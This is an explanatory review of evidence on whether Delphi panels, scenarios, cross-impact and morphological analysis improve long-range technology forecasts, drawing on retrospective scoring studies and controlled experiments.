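# Do structured futures methods improve long-range technology forecasts? The evidence on Delphi, scenarios, cross-impact and morphological analysis

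## What are structured futures methods, and what would count as an improvement?

Structured futures methods are set procedures for eliciting, combining or organising people's judgments about the future. Armed forces, companies and governments have used them since the 1940s, mainly for questions about technology. Four of the best known are the Delphi method, scenarios, cross-impact analysis and morphological analysis.

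Structured futures methods are meant for decisions that commit money now to technologies whose success or failure won't be clear for ten years or more. A government choosing which energy research to fund faces such a decision, as does an air force choosing which aircraft to develop. Hard data rarely extend that far ahead, and the cheapest substitute is to ask experts. Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, a paper for the RAND Corporation (a research organisation founded to advise the US Air Force), described what often goes wrong. Equally competent experts give different answers, so the decision-maker either picks one, sometimes only because of friendship or prestige, or convenes a committee. The committee member who talks most tends to sway the rest, and the studies Dalkey cited found no significant link between that influence and competence in the subject. Unstructured judgment, meaning forecasts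 that one expert or an ordinary discussion group makes without a set procedure, is still common. Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007), in *The current state of scenario development*, thought it was probably the most used technique, even among professional futurists.

### The four methods

RAND developed Delphi in the 1950s. According to McKiernan's *Delphi Method*, its founders argued that expert opinion is a legitimate source of data where a science has no established laws on which to build a model. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, described the aim as getting the most reliable consensus that a group of experts can offer. A panel anonymously answers a list of questions, such as the year by which some device will work, in two or more rounds, with feedback on the group's answers between rounds. The method produces a median,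 a spread around it and a record of the panel's reasons.

Herman Kahn began writing scenarios at RAND early in the Cold War, to think through how a nuclear war might start and proceed. A scenario is an internally consistent account of one way the future could unfold. Writers start from the present and the uncertainties they think matter most, and usually produce a handful of these stories without assigning probabilities. Most consultants now use a version that goes back to Pierre Wack's work at Royal Dutch Shell in the 1970s. They take two uncertainties, give each two extremes, and write one story for each of the four combinations. But the word "scenario" covers many other approaches too. Bishop and colleagues counted 23 variations in eight categories, and more than two dozen definitions.

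Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer, who had also worked on Delphi, devised cross-impact analysis in 1966. In *Cross-Impact Method*, Gordon (1994) recalls that its first application was a card game called *Future*, which Kaiser Aluminum gave away for its centenary. Each card described a possible event and gave its probability. Players rolled a twenty-sided die to determine whether the event happened, and if it did, they raised or lowered the probabilities of other events by the amounts on the back of the card. For a forecast, experts supply the same kinds of information: a list of events (usually 10 to 40), a probability for each, and a judgment of how each event would change the probability of every other. A computer then calculates revised probabilities for the whole list.

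Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss astrophysicist at the California Institute of Technology, developed morphological analysis in the 1940s. In his *Halley lecture* (1948), he called it "nothing more than an orderly way of looking at things", though he also credited it with much of the wartime progress in jet engines. The analyst lists the main dimensions of a problem and the values each could take, then removes the inconsistent combinations. Ritchey (2002), in *General Morphological Analysis*, gives a simple example with five colours, five textures and three sizes, which make 75 combinations before any are removed. The output is the set of remaining combinations, with no dates and, in the basic method, no probabilities.

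### Better than what?

Any claim that one of these methods improves on expert opinion needs a baseline. The easiest to beat is one expert's intuition, which *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (National Research Council, 2010) calls a "genius forecast". Another is the unaided average, the mean or median of forecasts by people who never interact. A third is a discussion group, which most organisations would otherwise use. A fourth is a trend line, which extends a measured past trend without consulting experts.

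Dalkey pointed out that the median of a set of estimates is always at least as accurate as half of them. If the true figure is above the median, for example, every estimate at or below the median is at least as far off, and those make up at least half the set. A procedure that ends by taking a median has this advantage even before the panel sees any feedback, so beating the typical single expert may show only that averaging works.

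Whether Delphi looks like an improvement depends on what it is compared with. In their review *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, Rowe and Wright (1999) found that Delphi was more accurate than averages of unaided estimates in twelve studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. It beat discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two, but showed no consistent advantage over other structured group procedures. The choice of baseline can also change the result within a single experiment. In *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, Graefe and Armstrong (2010) randomly assigned 227 students to groups that estimated ten factual percentages. Some groups used prediction markets, in which people trade contracts whose payoff depends on the right answer. The markets were more accurate than participants' own prior estimates but improved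 little on a simple average, and they did worse than face-to-face meetings on three of the ten questions and better on none.

Comparisons with trend lines give equally mixed results. McKiernan reports that one company's Delphi panel forecast a new product's sales over two years with an error of 4–5%, compared with 10–15% for quantitative methods and about 20% for unstructured forecasts. This is weak evidence about forecasts a decade ahead, because it covers one product over a short period. But *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* cites a 2021 study by Meng and colleagues in which experience curves outperformed formal elicitations of expert opinion in forecasting the costs of energy technologies. Experience curves project costs from how they have fallen as cumulative production grew.

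Another baseline, which experimenters can easily forget, is the same people reconsidering their answers without feedback. In an early RAND experiment, 23 respondents answered twenty almanac questions twice, with feedback in between. Eleven others reconsidered their answers without feedback or a reminder of what they had first put down, and on the second round they were just as accurate as the group that received feedback. Without that control group, the experimenters would have attributed any improvement from reconsidering to the feedback.

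### Accuracy, coverage and decision quality

A method can also be better by producing more accurate forecasts, covering more of what could happen, or leading to better decisions. Evidence that it does one of these does not show that it does the others.

Accuracy is the simplest to define. For a quantity or a date, it is the distance between forecast and outcome. If a panel expected a device by 2015 and nobody has built it yet, the error is still growing, so its final size is unknown. For probabilities, one test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen.

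Calibration by itself is not enough. If 30% of the events on a list come true, someone who says "30%" every time has perfect calibration and has told the planner nothing about which ones to expect. The Brier score penalises both faults. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, used it in its original form: for each possible outcome, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it did not, square the result, and add up. On a two-outcome question, a forecast of 90% scores

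(0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if the event happens, and

(0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62 if it does not.

A score of 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. A forecast of 50% scores 0.5 whether or not the event happens. Many authors count only one of the two terms, which halves every figure, so scores from different studies are not always on the same scale. The forecaster who says "30%" every time averages 0.42. A colleague who gives 90% to a quarter of the same events and 10% to the rest, and is calibrated at both levels, averages 0.18.

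The score also discourages forecasters from misstating their beliefs. Someone who believes an event is 90% likely has an expected score of 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1.62 = 0.18 if they say so. Stating either 100% or 80% instead worsens the expected score to 0.20.

This arithmetic requires probabilities, and most scenario sets have none. Suppose a company publishes four scenarios and the world comes to resemble the third. The writers did well if they privately gave that scenario a 70% chance and badly if they gave it 5%, but the published set would be the same either way. The other three scenarios don't count as errors, since four incompatible futures could never all come true.

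Practitioners reply that scenarios were never meant as predictions. In *The Use of Scenarios*, Kahn (1967) answered the charge that scenarios may be divorced from reality by saying that the scenario "is not used as a predictive device". Shell similarly states in *The 2026 Energy Security Scenarios* (2026) that its scenarios are meant to stretch management to consider even remotely possible events, though it does so in a cautionary note where it also tells investors not to rely on them. The reply is a fair reason not to mark a scenario wrong because it did not happen, but the method still needs some other evidence in its favour. Kahn also held that critics should blame particular unrealistic scenarios rather than the method, which would make the method very hard to fault, however many poor scenarios it produced.

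The other evidence would have to concern coverage or decisions. Kahn's first argument for scenarios was coverage. He said they call attention to a "larger range of possibilities" and weaken the habit of projecting the present forward. Coverage can be measured by waiting to see whether any scenario in the set comes close to what happens. The National Research Council describes a failure of coverage in which early forecasters of the personal computer, the mobile phone and the internet missed the market because they did not imagine falling prices and network effects working together. But anyone can achieve coverage by writing enough scenarios, or vague enough ones. Five uncertainties with three values each make 243 combinations, and at least one will fit almost any outcome that those five uncertainties can describe. A fair comparison holds the number and detail of the scenarios fixed, and compares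 them with the possibilities that the same experts would have listed unaided.

The National Research Council puts decisions ahead of accuracy and counts a forecast as successful if the decisions based on it turn out better than they would have without it. People who pay for forecasts surely want this, but it is the hardest benefit to observe, because nobody sees how the organisation would have fared without the forecast, and a sound decision can turn out badly through luck. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as ratings of the resulting plan or participants' satisfaction. Satisfaction is a poor substitute for measuring the benefit. Graefe and Armstrong's students preferred talking in person to working through a computer, yet overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the methods.

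### The ideal experiment

A convincing test of long-range accuracy would randomly assign a large pool of experts to forecast alone, in an ordinary discussion, or with one of the methods that yield numbers. Everyone would get the same questions and the same amount of time, and the experimenters would add a trend line for comparison wherever past data allowed. They would then wait ten years or more for the outcomes. Random assignment matters because firms that pay for a scenario exercise may already be better run than firms that do not. The questions have to be the same because a mediocre forecaster can outscore a good one by answering easier questions. They also need to span several fields, since one war or oil shock can upset dozens of energy forecasts at once. The same design could test coverage if judges compared each set of scenarios with the outcome without knowing which method had produced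 it. Testing whether the methods improve decisions would require organisations that agree to have their planning method assigned at random.

The tournament that Mellers and colleagues studied, which a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2013, came close to this standard except in how far ahead people forecast. In its first year, they randomly assigned 1,593 forecasters to nine conditions. People who worked alone but could see the spread of others' forecasts were more accurate than people who worked alone without seeing it, and members of teams were more accurate still. People given a 45-minute lesson in scenario thinking were more accurate than people given no training, but less accurate than people given a lesson in probability. These scores are averages over individual forecasters, so they don't show whether a team's combined forecast would have been more accurate than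 the average forecast of unaided people working alone. The questions were about geopolitics and stayed open for an average of 102 days, about a thirty-sixth of ten years.

Very few comparable experiments span a decade or more. Most of the evidence comes either from laboratory studies, which have control groups but use questions whose answers are already in an almanac, or from old forecasts such as RAND's 1964 Delphi survey, which covered up to fifty years but had no control group.

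## How accurate have technology forecasts been at ten years and beyond?

Several researchers have counted how many old technology forecasts came true. For forecasts more than ten years ahead, their headline success rates range from 14% to 76%. Much of that gap probably comes from differences in how they counted, and very little of it helps in choosing between forecasting methods.

### Whether something happens, and when

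The largest collection of technology forecasts began as a project for the US Department of Defense. Analysts at the Tauri Group, a consultancy later renamed Bryce Space and Technology, took forecasts from published documents, sorted them by method and other attributes, and looked for evidence that each predicted event had happened. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine attributes and found that only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

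A forecast counted as a success if the event missed the predicted year by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that year, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti (2018) report in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* that 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded by this rule, and only 14% of longer ones. They add that Fye's team discarded forecasts more than twenty years ahead as outliers, so the 14% describes forecasts of roughly 11 to 20 years.

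Quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, gave the most accurate forecasts. Expert methods produced the most forecasts of events that had happened at all. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. But predicting whether something will happen is an easier test, because it has no deadline. If experts forecast a device for 1990 and it arrives in 2010, the forecast still counts as correct.

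Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, extended the work in 2012. According to the website New Space Economy, analysts found 2,092 forecasts specific enough to assess and verified 1,055 of them, so the study's success rates cover only about half of the sample. Forecasts based on numerical trends again did better than those based on opinion, and short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones.

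### The follow-up on long-range forecasts

Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker, then commissioned a study of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) drew on 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, which covered population, the economy, energy and the environment as well as technology. The analysts verified the outcomes of 435 of the 761 assessable forecasts, and 152 of those 435 (35%) succeeded under the same 30% rule. The rate for technology alone was 37%.

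The table shows results for the five methods with more than a handful of forecasts. The last column ignores timing and excludes a few extreme outliers.

| Method | Forecasts verified | Happened near the predicted date | Happened at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 80 | 48% | 67% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 37 | 41% | 69% |
| Models | 109 | 38% | 59% |
| Gaming and scenarios | 133 | 30% | 50% |
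| Expert sourcing | 61 | 16% | 33% |

Experts came last in both columns, so the earlier finding that they are good at predicting whether a development will happen did not hold up here. This is weak evidence about experts in general, though, because all but one of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single document, the Delphi study that Gordon and Helmer ran at RAND in 1964.

That panel's forecasts were also hard to interpret. One was that by 1984 the military would be using a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament". The bazooka, which fits that description, dates from 1942, so the analysts suspected they had misunderstood the forecast. The expert forecasts that came true did so about six years earlier than predicted, on average. The panel may have been too cautious, but loose wording could also produce this pattern, since a checker can match a vague description to the earliest thing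 that fits it.

The result for quantitative trend analysis, in the top row, also depends heavily on one document. NASA's *Outlook for Space* supplied 28 of the 80 quantitative forecasts and half of the successes. Without it, the success rate falls to 37% (19 of 52), level with models. Differences in subject matter also affect the comparison between methods. Economic forecasts had the lowest success rate of any subject, at 18%, and more than half of them came from gaming and scenarios.

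Mullins also concluded that every method beats an uninformed guess, which she calculated would succeed 21% of the time. The statistical test can't support that, because it could only show whether a method was worse than guessing. With the outliers removed, the experts succeeded 17% of the time. This was not significantly worse than guessing (p = 0.30), but that is no evidence that they were better. An appendix reports the same test on all 61 expert forecasts, of which 9 succeeded. The p-value there is 0.04, which by the usual convention would mean that the experts were worse than guessing.

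Success rates barely changed with the time horizon: 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. But the 30% rule allows a larger error at longer horizons, so guesses succeed more often. Counting the predicted year itself, a ten-year forecast has a window of seven years and a thirty-year forecast has one of 19. The 21% success rate for guessing is an average over horizons and assumes an event is equally likely in any of 59 years. On the same assumption, a guess succeeds 12% of the time at ten years and 32% of the time at thirty. Forecasters therefore did almost three times as well as guessing at ten years, but their advantage was much smaller beyond twenty.

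Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, also objected to the scoring because Mullins treated nearly every statement as a claim about when something would first happen, even when it was about something else. In 1978, for example, forecasters expected 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 to be employed in 1990. The true figure of 58.5% was fairly close, but the forecast was scored as a failure because employment had already reached 55% in 1985, just outside the permitted window. A 1975 forecast of which antennas NASA's deep-space stations would have in 1985 was also scored as a failure, because the stations already had them in 1972. Open Philanthropy advised against drawing major conclusions from the study, though it thought others might usefully score the same forecasts differently.

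### Computing has been easier to forecast

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel rate all of them, and the panel judged fewer than half to be good and timely. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, but no other field did better than 50%.

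*Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how eight judges rated each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?". A forecast passed if its average rating was at least "Okay", and about 45% did. The judges gave some of their best ratings to the pervasive use of computers in business and to satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and some of their worst to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

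Whether 45% is a poor result depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list, which Muehlhauser takes to mean that they expected about that share to come true. If they had given each innovation a 90% chance, their average two-term Brier score would have been 0.45 × 0.02 + 0.55 × 1.62 = 0.90, worse than the 0.50 they would have scored by answering "50%" every time. But Kahn and Wiener also disclaimed any attempt to predict particular aspects of the future, and Muehlhauser grants that he may be misreading their intent.

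Kott and Perconti, senior officials at the US Army Research Laboratory, found a similar divide between fields in military technology. They searched publications from 1990 to 2000 for descriptions of warfare in 2020 and chose five sources, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel. They extracted 81 statements from these sources. Ten senior Army scientists then judged, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether each technology existed anywhere in the world. A technology counted as existing if there was a tested and qualified system, a product on sale or an experimental deployment.

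The average score was 0.76. Statements about sensing, computing, electronic warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. For weapons that strike targets in direct view, the average was 0.50.

The fivefold gap between the novelist and his fellow authors and the people in Fye's sample, who scored 14%, probably overstates the difference in forecasting skill, because the novelist's group had an easier test. A technology counted if it arrived at any time up to 2020, so forecasts weren't penalised for being too late. Kott and Perconti left out statements that were too vague to assess. They also removed the authors' hedges, turning "it is possible" into a plain assertion. Because they pooled authors who disagreed, some statements contradict each other. For example, one predicts an electromagnetic gun on an aerial gunship, and another predicts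 that no ground or air platform will have one. When Kott and Perconti instead assessed whether each statement pointed to a promising direction for research, the score rose to 89%.

Kott and Perconti also did not count technologies that arrived but were missing from their list of forecasts. They call this perhaps the most profound limitation of their work, and say that missing a technology is just as serious as forecasting one that never appears. A list can therefore score 0.76 for accuracy and still omit many of the technologies that arrived.

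The greater accuracy of computing forecasts is harder to dismiss as a quirk of scoring, because Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robotics were more accurate than others, though they could not say why. Albright suggested that the reason was that computing power was already rising steadily, and its cost falling, in 1967. If these trends explain the accuracy, the record gives reason for confidence in forecasts of anything with a long and stable trend behind it, but much less in forecasts of whether a trend will break.

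### Why old forecasts are hard to learn from

Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the long-range study for Open Philanthropy, hoped such records would show how far to trust forecasts of ten years or more. His *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) explains why he learned so little from them.

Vague wording is the most visible obstacle to checking forecasts. In 1977 forecasters expected the average American car to do 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000, which anyone with the right statistics can check because it gives a unit, a country and a year. In 1964 the RAND panel expected "reliable weather forecasts" to be in use between 1972 and 1988. The panel never specified how accurate they had to be, so next-day forecasts might have qualified as reliable and two-week forecasts might not. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check decades later. When the analysts tried to verify a 1967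 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, they found two sources that disagreed, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

Most forecasters also did not say how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. Words such as "likely" are too imprecise for this, because people use them to mean very different probabilities.

There is also usually no baseline, such as a trend line or a poll of educated people taken at the time, to show how hard the questions were. Muehlhauser did not find the random-guess benchmarks in the Tauri and Bryce studies convincing. Some forecasts in those studies, such as one that fusion would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, do not predict when something will happen, so there is no date to guess at random.

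Forecasters also had weak incentives to be accurate. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent long-range studies ever went back to check them, and forecasters who expect no check have less reason to be careful. The old records may therefore understate how well people can forecast when they know their forecasts will be checked.

Hardly anyone assigned forecasters to methods at random. This last problem matters most for comparing methods, and better question-writing would not remove it, though it would remove the first few. Forecasters choose a method to suit the question. They extend a trend when they have a measured series and turn to a panel of experts when they don't, as with a device that nobody has built. A higher success rate for trend forecasts may therefore only show that questions with good data are easier.

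### Probabilities that ran for 25 years

One set of long-range forecasts avoids several of these faults. In 1988 and 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked people to estimate the probability of certain political changes within 5, 10 and 25 years, and by 2022 he could score the answers. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. The topics were geopolitical, but one of them, the spread of nuclear weapons, is partly about technology.

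Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly become a nuclear power. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about secession and border changes. The researchers counted people as specialists if they had worked professionally on the topic. There were four nuclear specialists in 1988, and eleven nuclear specialists and nine border specialists in 1997.

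Tetlock and colleagues used the one-term Brier score, which gives figures half as large as the two-term version. In 25-year forecasts about nuclear weapons, specialists scored 0.05 and generalists 0.08. The researchers' baseline was a hypothetical forecaster who knew what share of the candidates would acquire nuclear weapons, but not which ones, and gave each candidate that probability. This forecaster would have scored 0.10. In 25-year forecasts about borders, both groups scored 0.15, against 0.17 for the same kind of baseline.

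The specialists were more accurate without simply giving every country a higher probability. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), a reply to commentators, lists the average 25-year forecasts by country. Specialists gave India, Pakistan and North Korea, which all went on to test nuclear weapons openly, chances of 71–75%, while generalists gave them 51–54%. Specialists gave lower probabilities than generalists to most of the countries that never tested a weapon. Iran was an exception, at 52% against 46%.

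The reply also measures how well people told future nuclear powers from the rest. The score is the chance that a forecaster rated a randomly chosen case that happened as more likely than one that did not, so guessing scores 0.5. As the forecast horizon lengthened from 5 to 25 years, specialists' scores on nuclear weapons fell only from 0.98 to 0.97, and generalists' from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, scores fell from 0.86 to 0.75. So how much accuracy fell with time depended a good deal on the subject. Tetlock and colleagues favour the explanation of Daniel Treisman, one of the commentators, that a state needs a fairly definite set of means and motives to build a bomb, whereas borders change for many local reasons that no one specialist can master.

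This is the best evidence here that people can forecast anything useful 25 years ahead, but there isn't much of it. The result on nuclear weapons depends on three countries, two of which appear in both years' questions. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's weaknesses. The samples were small, and the measure of expertise was crude. Forecasters had about a minute per country and had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of all answers were zero. The researchers had also picked slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success. They present the study as a reason to run better ones.

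They did test one procedure fairly, which was how to combine forecasts. They pooled the same answers using a plain average and a more elaborate formula. The formula starts from the base rate, meaning how often such events happen, and uses each person's departure from it to estimate how much separate information the group holds. With enough forecasters, both methods beat the typical individual. The formula did best at 5 and 10 years, but the plain average was slightly ahead at 25 years, even though the researchers had given the formula the true base rates, which nobody could have known in 1997.

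Averaging also helped most at 25 years, and each additional forecaster improved accuracy less than the one before. This required only a questionnaire and an hour or two of each person's time. A Delphi panel or scenario workshop costs more, so it would have to be more accurate than that average on the same questions to justify its cost as a forecasting method.

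## Does the Delphi method beat unstructured judgment in controlled experiments?

In controlled experiments, Delphi panels have usually been more accurate than discussion groups and than the plain average of people's separate estimates. But the gains have mostly been modest. Most of the experiments also asked students general-knowledge questions, so they are only indirect evidence about forecasts ten years ahead.

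### From first answers to final median

Rowe and Wright, in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (2001), describe the classic Delphi procedure. It starts with an open round, in which panellists name the issues they think matter. The facilitator turns these into a questionnaire, which each panellist answers privately, for example by giving the year by which some device is as likely as not to be working. The facilitator then sends everyone the median answer and the quartiles, which mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers. Panellists can then revise their answers. Anyone whose answer falls outside the quartiles may have to explain why, and the facilitator shares the explanation anonymously.

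Anonymity is meant to make panellists judge an argument on its merits rather than its author's rank, and to let them change their minds without losing face. The rounds stop when the answers stop changing much, whether or not the panel agrees. Rowe and Wright think it would be a mistake to continue the rounds to force a consensus if two camps have good reasons for different forecasts. The final forecast is the median or mean of the answers from the last round, with every panellist counting equally.

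Three Delphi rounds generally seem to be enough, though the evidence is thin. One experiment found that estimates improved up to the fourth round, and another found that accuracy fell after the third. Panellists also drop out of long exercises. *Delphi with feedback of rationales*, by Belton, Wright and colleagues, cites evidence that when many panellists drop out, those with dissenting views are more likely to leave. A panel can therefore appear to converge partly because the people who disagreed have left.

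### When revising makes a panel more accurate

Suppose five panellists estimate what share of a country's new cars will be electric in ten years. They answer 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, and the true figure turns out to be 45%. The mean and the median are both 30%, so the panel's estimate is 15 points too low. The facilitator reports the 30%, and some panellists move their estimates halfway towards it.

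| Panellist | First answer | If only A and B move | If only D and E move | If everyone moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| B | 20% | 25% | 20% | 25% |
| C | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| D | 40% | 40% | 35% | 35% |
| E | 50% | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| **Mean** | 30% | 33% | 27% | 30% |
| **Median** | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

A and B are the least accurate panellists, and D and E the most accurate. The mean improves if only A and B move toward it, and gets worse if only D and E do. If everyone moves halfway to the mean, the mean stays the same and the range of answers halves, so the panel looks much more certain but is no more accurate.

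The median doesn't change in any of these cases, because panellists who move towards it without passing it can't shift it. It changes only if someone crosses it or, like C, starts on it and moves away. A panellist who has seen only the median has little reason to do either, but one who has read an argument might. If C finds out why E expects batteries to become cheaper and moves to 40%, the median rises to 40% and the error shrinks to 5 points. If A makes a persuasive but mistaken case and C moves to 20%, the error grows to 25 points.

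Delphi corrects errors only if the less accurate panellists change their answers more than the accurate ones, or if panellists are persuaded by the better arguments. Parenté and Anderson-Parenté proposed in 1987 that the more expert panellists, the "hold-outs", usually keep their answers while the less expert "swingers" drift towards the group. Rowe and Wright found some support for this in a 1996 experiment, in which panellists who were more accurate in the first round changed their answers less and the group average moved towards theirs.

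But panellists may stick to their estimates because they are confident, whether or not they are right. A 1975 experiment found that confident panellists changed their estimates less, although Rowe and Wright found no sign of this in their own experiment. If confidence determines who changes, a panel improves only when its more confident members are also more accurate, and several studies have found no relationship between self-rated expertise and accuracy.

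Delphi also needs at least one panellist who knows something about the subject. In 1971 Jolson and Rossow questioned panels of computing company staff and of naval personnel. Over the rounds, each panel became more accurate on questions from its own field and less accurate on questions from outside it. Rowe and Wright give the example of people guessing the diameter of Jupiter, who have little reason to stick to their first answers and so drift towards an average of other people's guesses. Experts forecasting a technology twenty years ahead may be in a similar position if none of them knows much about what will decide the outcome.

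### Reasons help more than averages

Feedback seems to do little good if panellists see only an average. Rowe and Wright report two experiments with control groups that answered again without feedback. Panels that received feedback did no better than these groups, and sometimes did worse. This agrees with RAND's early almanac experiment, in which people who reconsidered alone were just as accurate in the second round.

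In Rowe and Wright's 1996 experiment, some panellists reconsidered their forecasts without feedback, some saw the group's mean and median, and some read the other panellists' reasons but saw no averages. Accuracy improved most among those who read reasons. They changed their forecasts less often than the others, but their changes tended to be towards the truth. The other panellists made larger changes that did not tend to bring them closer to it.

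Rowe and Wright therefore recommend circulating reasons from every panellist, including those near the median, since two people can give the same number for quite different reasons. Online tools now make it easier to collect and distribute these explanations. To simulate panels of 7 to 19 people, Belton and colleagues gave each of 252 participants between 6 and 18 answers with reasons to read. They found no evidence that the larger panels overloaded or demotivated participants, but they measured how people experienced the task, not how accurate they were.

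### What is behind the tallies

Rowe and Wright's 2001 breakdown makes Delphi's twelve-to-two lead over unaided averages in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* look less decisive. Of the twelve studies, five found significant gains in accuracy over the rounds, and two of those five may have analysed the same data. Another five favoured Delphi more often than not, or by too little to reach statistical significance. The last two favoured it only in certain conditions. One was Jolson and Rossow's. In the other, panels became better at predicting when an event would happen but not whether it would.

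In many of these studies the unaided average was the panel's own first round. Rowe and Wright note that this may be a demanding baseline, since people who expect colleagues to see their answers may think harder. But comparing the last round with the first can't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of reconsidering. Sniezek (1989), in *An examination of group process in judgmental forecasting*, had existing work groups forecast sales using Delphi and three other techniques. All four beat the average of the forecasts members had made alone beforehand. One of the two largest improvements came in the first round of Delphi, before anyone had received feedback.

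Delphi was more accurate than discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one, but that count fell to three to one when Graefe and Armstrong removed two papers that had not measured accuracy on quantitative questions. Brockhoff's 1975 experiment, which Rowe and Wright count as supporting both sides, matters more than a single entry suggests because his Delphi groups were more accurate than discussion groups on almanac questions but less accurate on forecasting questions. Rowe and Wright note that the forecasting questions may have been harder. If so, the result is still a concern for long-range forecasts, which are harder still.

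Delphi is not consistently more accurate than other structured procedures. The most similar is the nominal group technique, in which people write down private estimates, discuss them face to face and then make private estimates again. Two studies found nominal groups more accurate, one found Delphi more accurate, and three found no notable difference. Delphi's practical advantage is that nobody has to travel. Making private estimates before and after an exchange of views, which is common to both methods, may matter more than whether the exchange is anonymous.

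Rowe and Wright think the experiments probably understate what Delphi can do, because most tested a weak version of it. Researchers have generally used students instead of experts, asked almanac questions instead of seeking real forecasts, and given participants only averages as feedback, without the reasons behind them. A panel of experts with full feedback might well do better, but hardly anyone has run that experiment. Rowe and Wright also warn that discussion groups in real organisations may have more knowledge and motivation than groups of students.

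Almanac questions have a more basic drawback as a test of long-range forecasting, because the answers already exist when the panel meets and some members may half remember them or know a related figure. A procedure that gets members to share this knowledge will improve the group's estimate. Nobody on a panel knows which technologies will be in use in twenty years, so there may be much less knowledge to share. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques from safety-critical industries, accordingly describes Delphi's record as good only for known quantities and near-term forecasts. It found only one study of long-term accuracy, which covered a thirty-year forecast about the mental health profession in the United States. It missed at least one other, Mullins's scoring of RAND's 1964 panel, but that panel had no control group.

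Graefe's thesis, *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods*, reports a field experiment on long-term forecasting problems in which Delphi and prediction markets performed equally well. This result doesn't show whether either method improves enough on an average of individual forecasts to justify the extra effort.

### Sackman's critique

RAND, where Delphi was developed, also published a harsh critique of it. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) judged about 150 Delphi studies by the standards psychologists apply to questionnaires and experiments. He found vague questions, snap judgments on complex issues and no consistent definition of an expert. He wrote that experts' and laypeople's answers were often indistinguishable, and he attributed the panels' agreement to "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". Most importantly, researchers had rarely checked the answers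 against outside evidence, so the method's accuracy was unknown. He recommended that companies and governments stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had shown that it worked.

Sackman admitted that he had not proved most Delphi results unreliable, and he did not compare Delphi with competing methods. Some of Delphi's defenders blamed poor execution. Linstone and Turoff, who edited a standard book on the method in 1975, suggested that it looks so simple that people without the necessary skills try it. That may be true, but a method so easy to get wrong has a practical weakness, and defenders could blame almost any failure on poor execution. Rowe and Wright concede that, on a harsh reading, researchers have tested so many versions of Delphi that we can learn little from the results about the method itself.

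Researchers have tested Delphi panels against known answers, as Sackman wanted, and the results mostly favour Delphi. The experiments also support part of his complaint about group suggestion. Rowe and Wright accept that feeding back averages alone may create the pressure to conform that Delphi was designed to remove. Sackman's central objection still applies to long-range surveys whose sponsors never go back to check the answers.

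### Newer experiments with people

Graefe and Armstrong compared four methods, with eleven groups of students using each, and found small differences in accuracy. On ten questions with percentage answers, such as the share of Americans aged 65 or over in 2000, the average error was 5.6 percentage points for Delphi groups, 5.9 for nominal groups, 7.1 for prediction markets and 7.2 for face-to-face meetings. These differences were not statistically significant. Delphi was the only method that significantly beat the average of its members' earlier estimates over all ten questions, and that was on a one-tailed test, which makes it easier for an improvement to count as significant.

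Graefe and Armstrong expected structured methods to do much better when members know different things, but the students in this experiment had no special knowledge to share. They also expected meetings to do worse in real organisations, where junior people may defer to senior ones. Both expectations are reasonable, but the experiment didn't test them.

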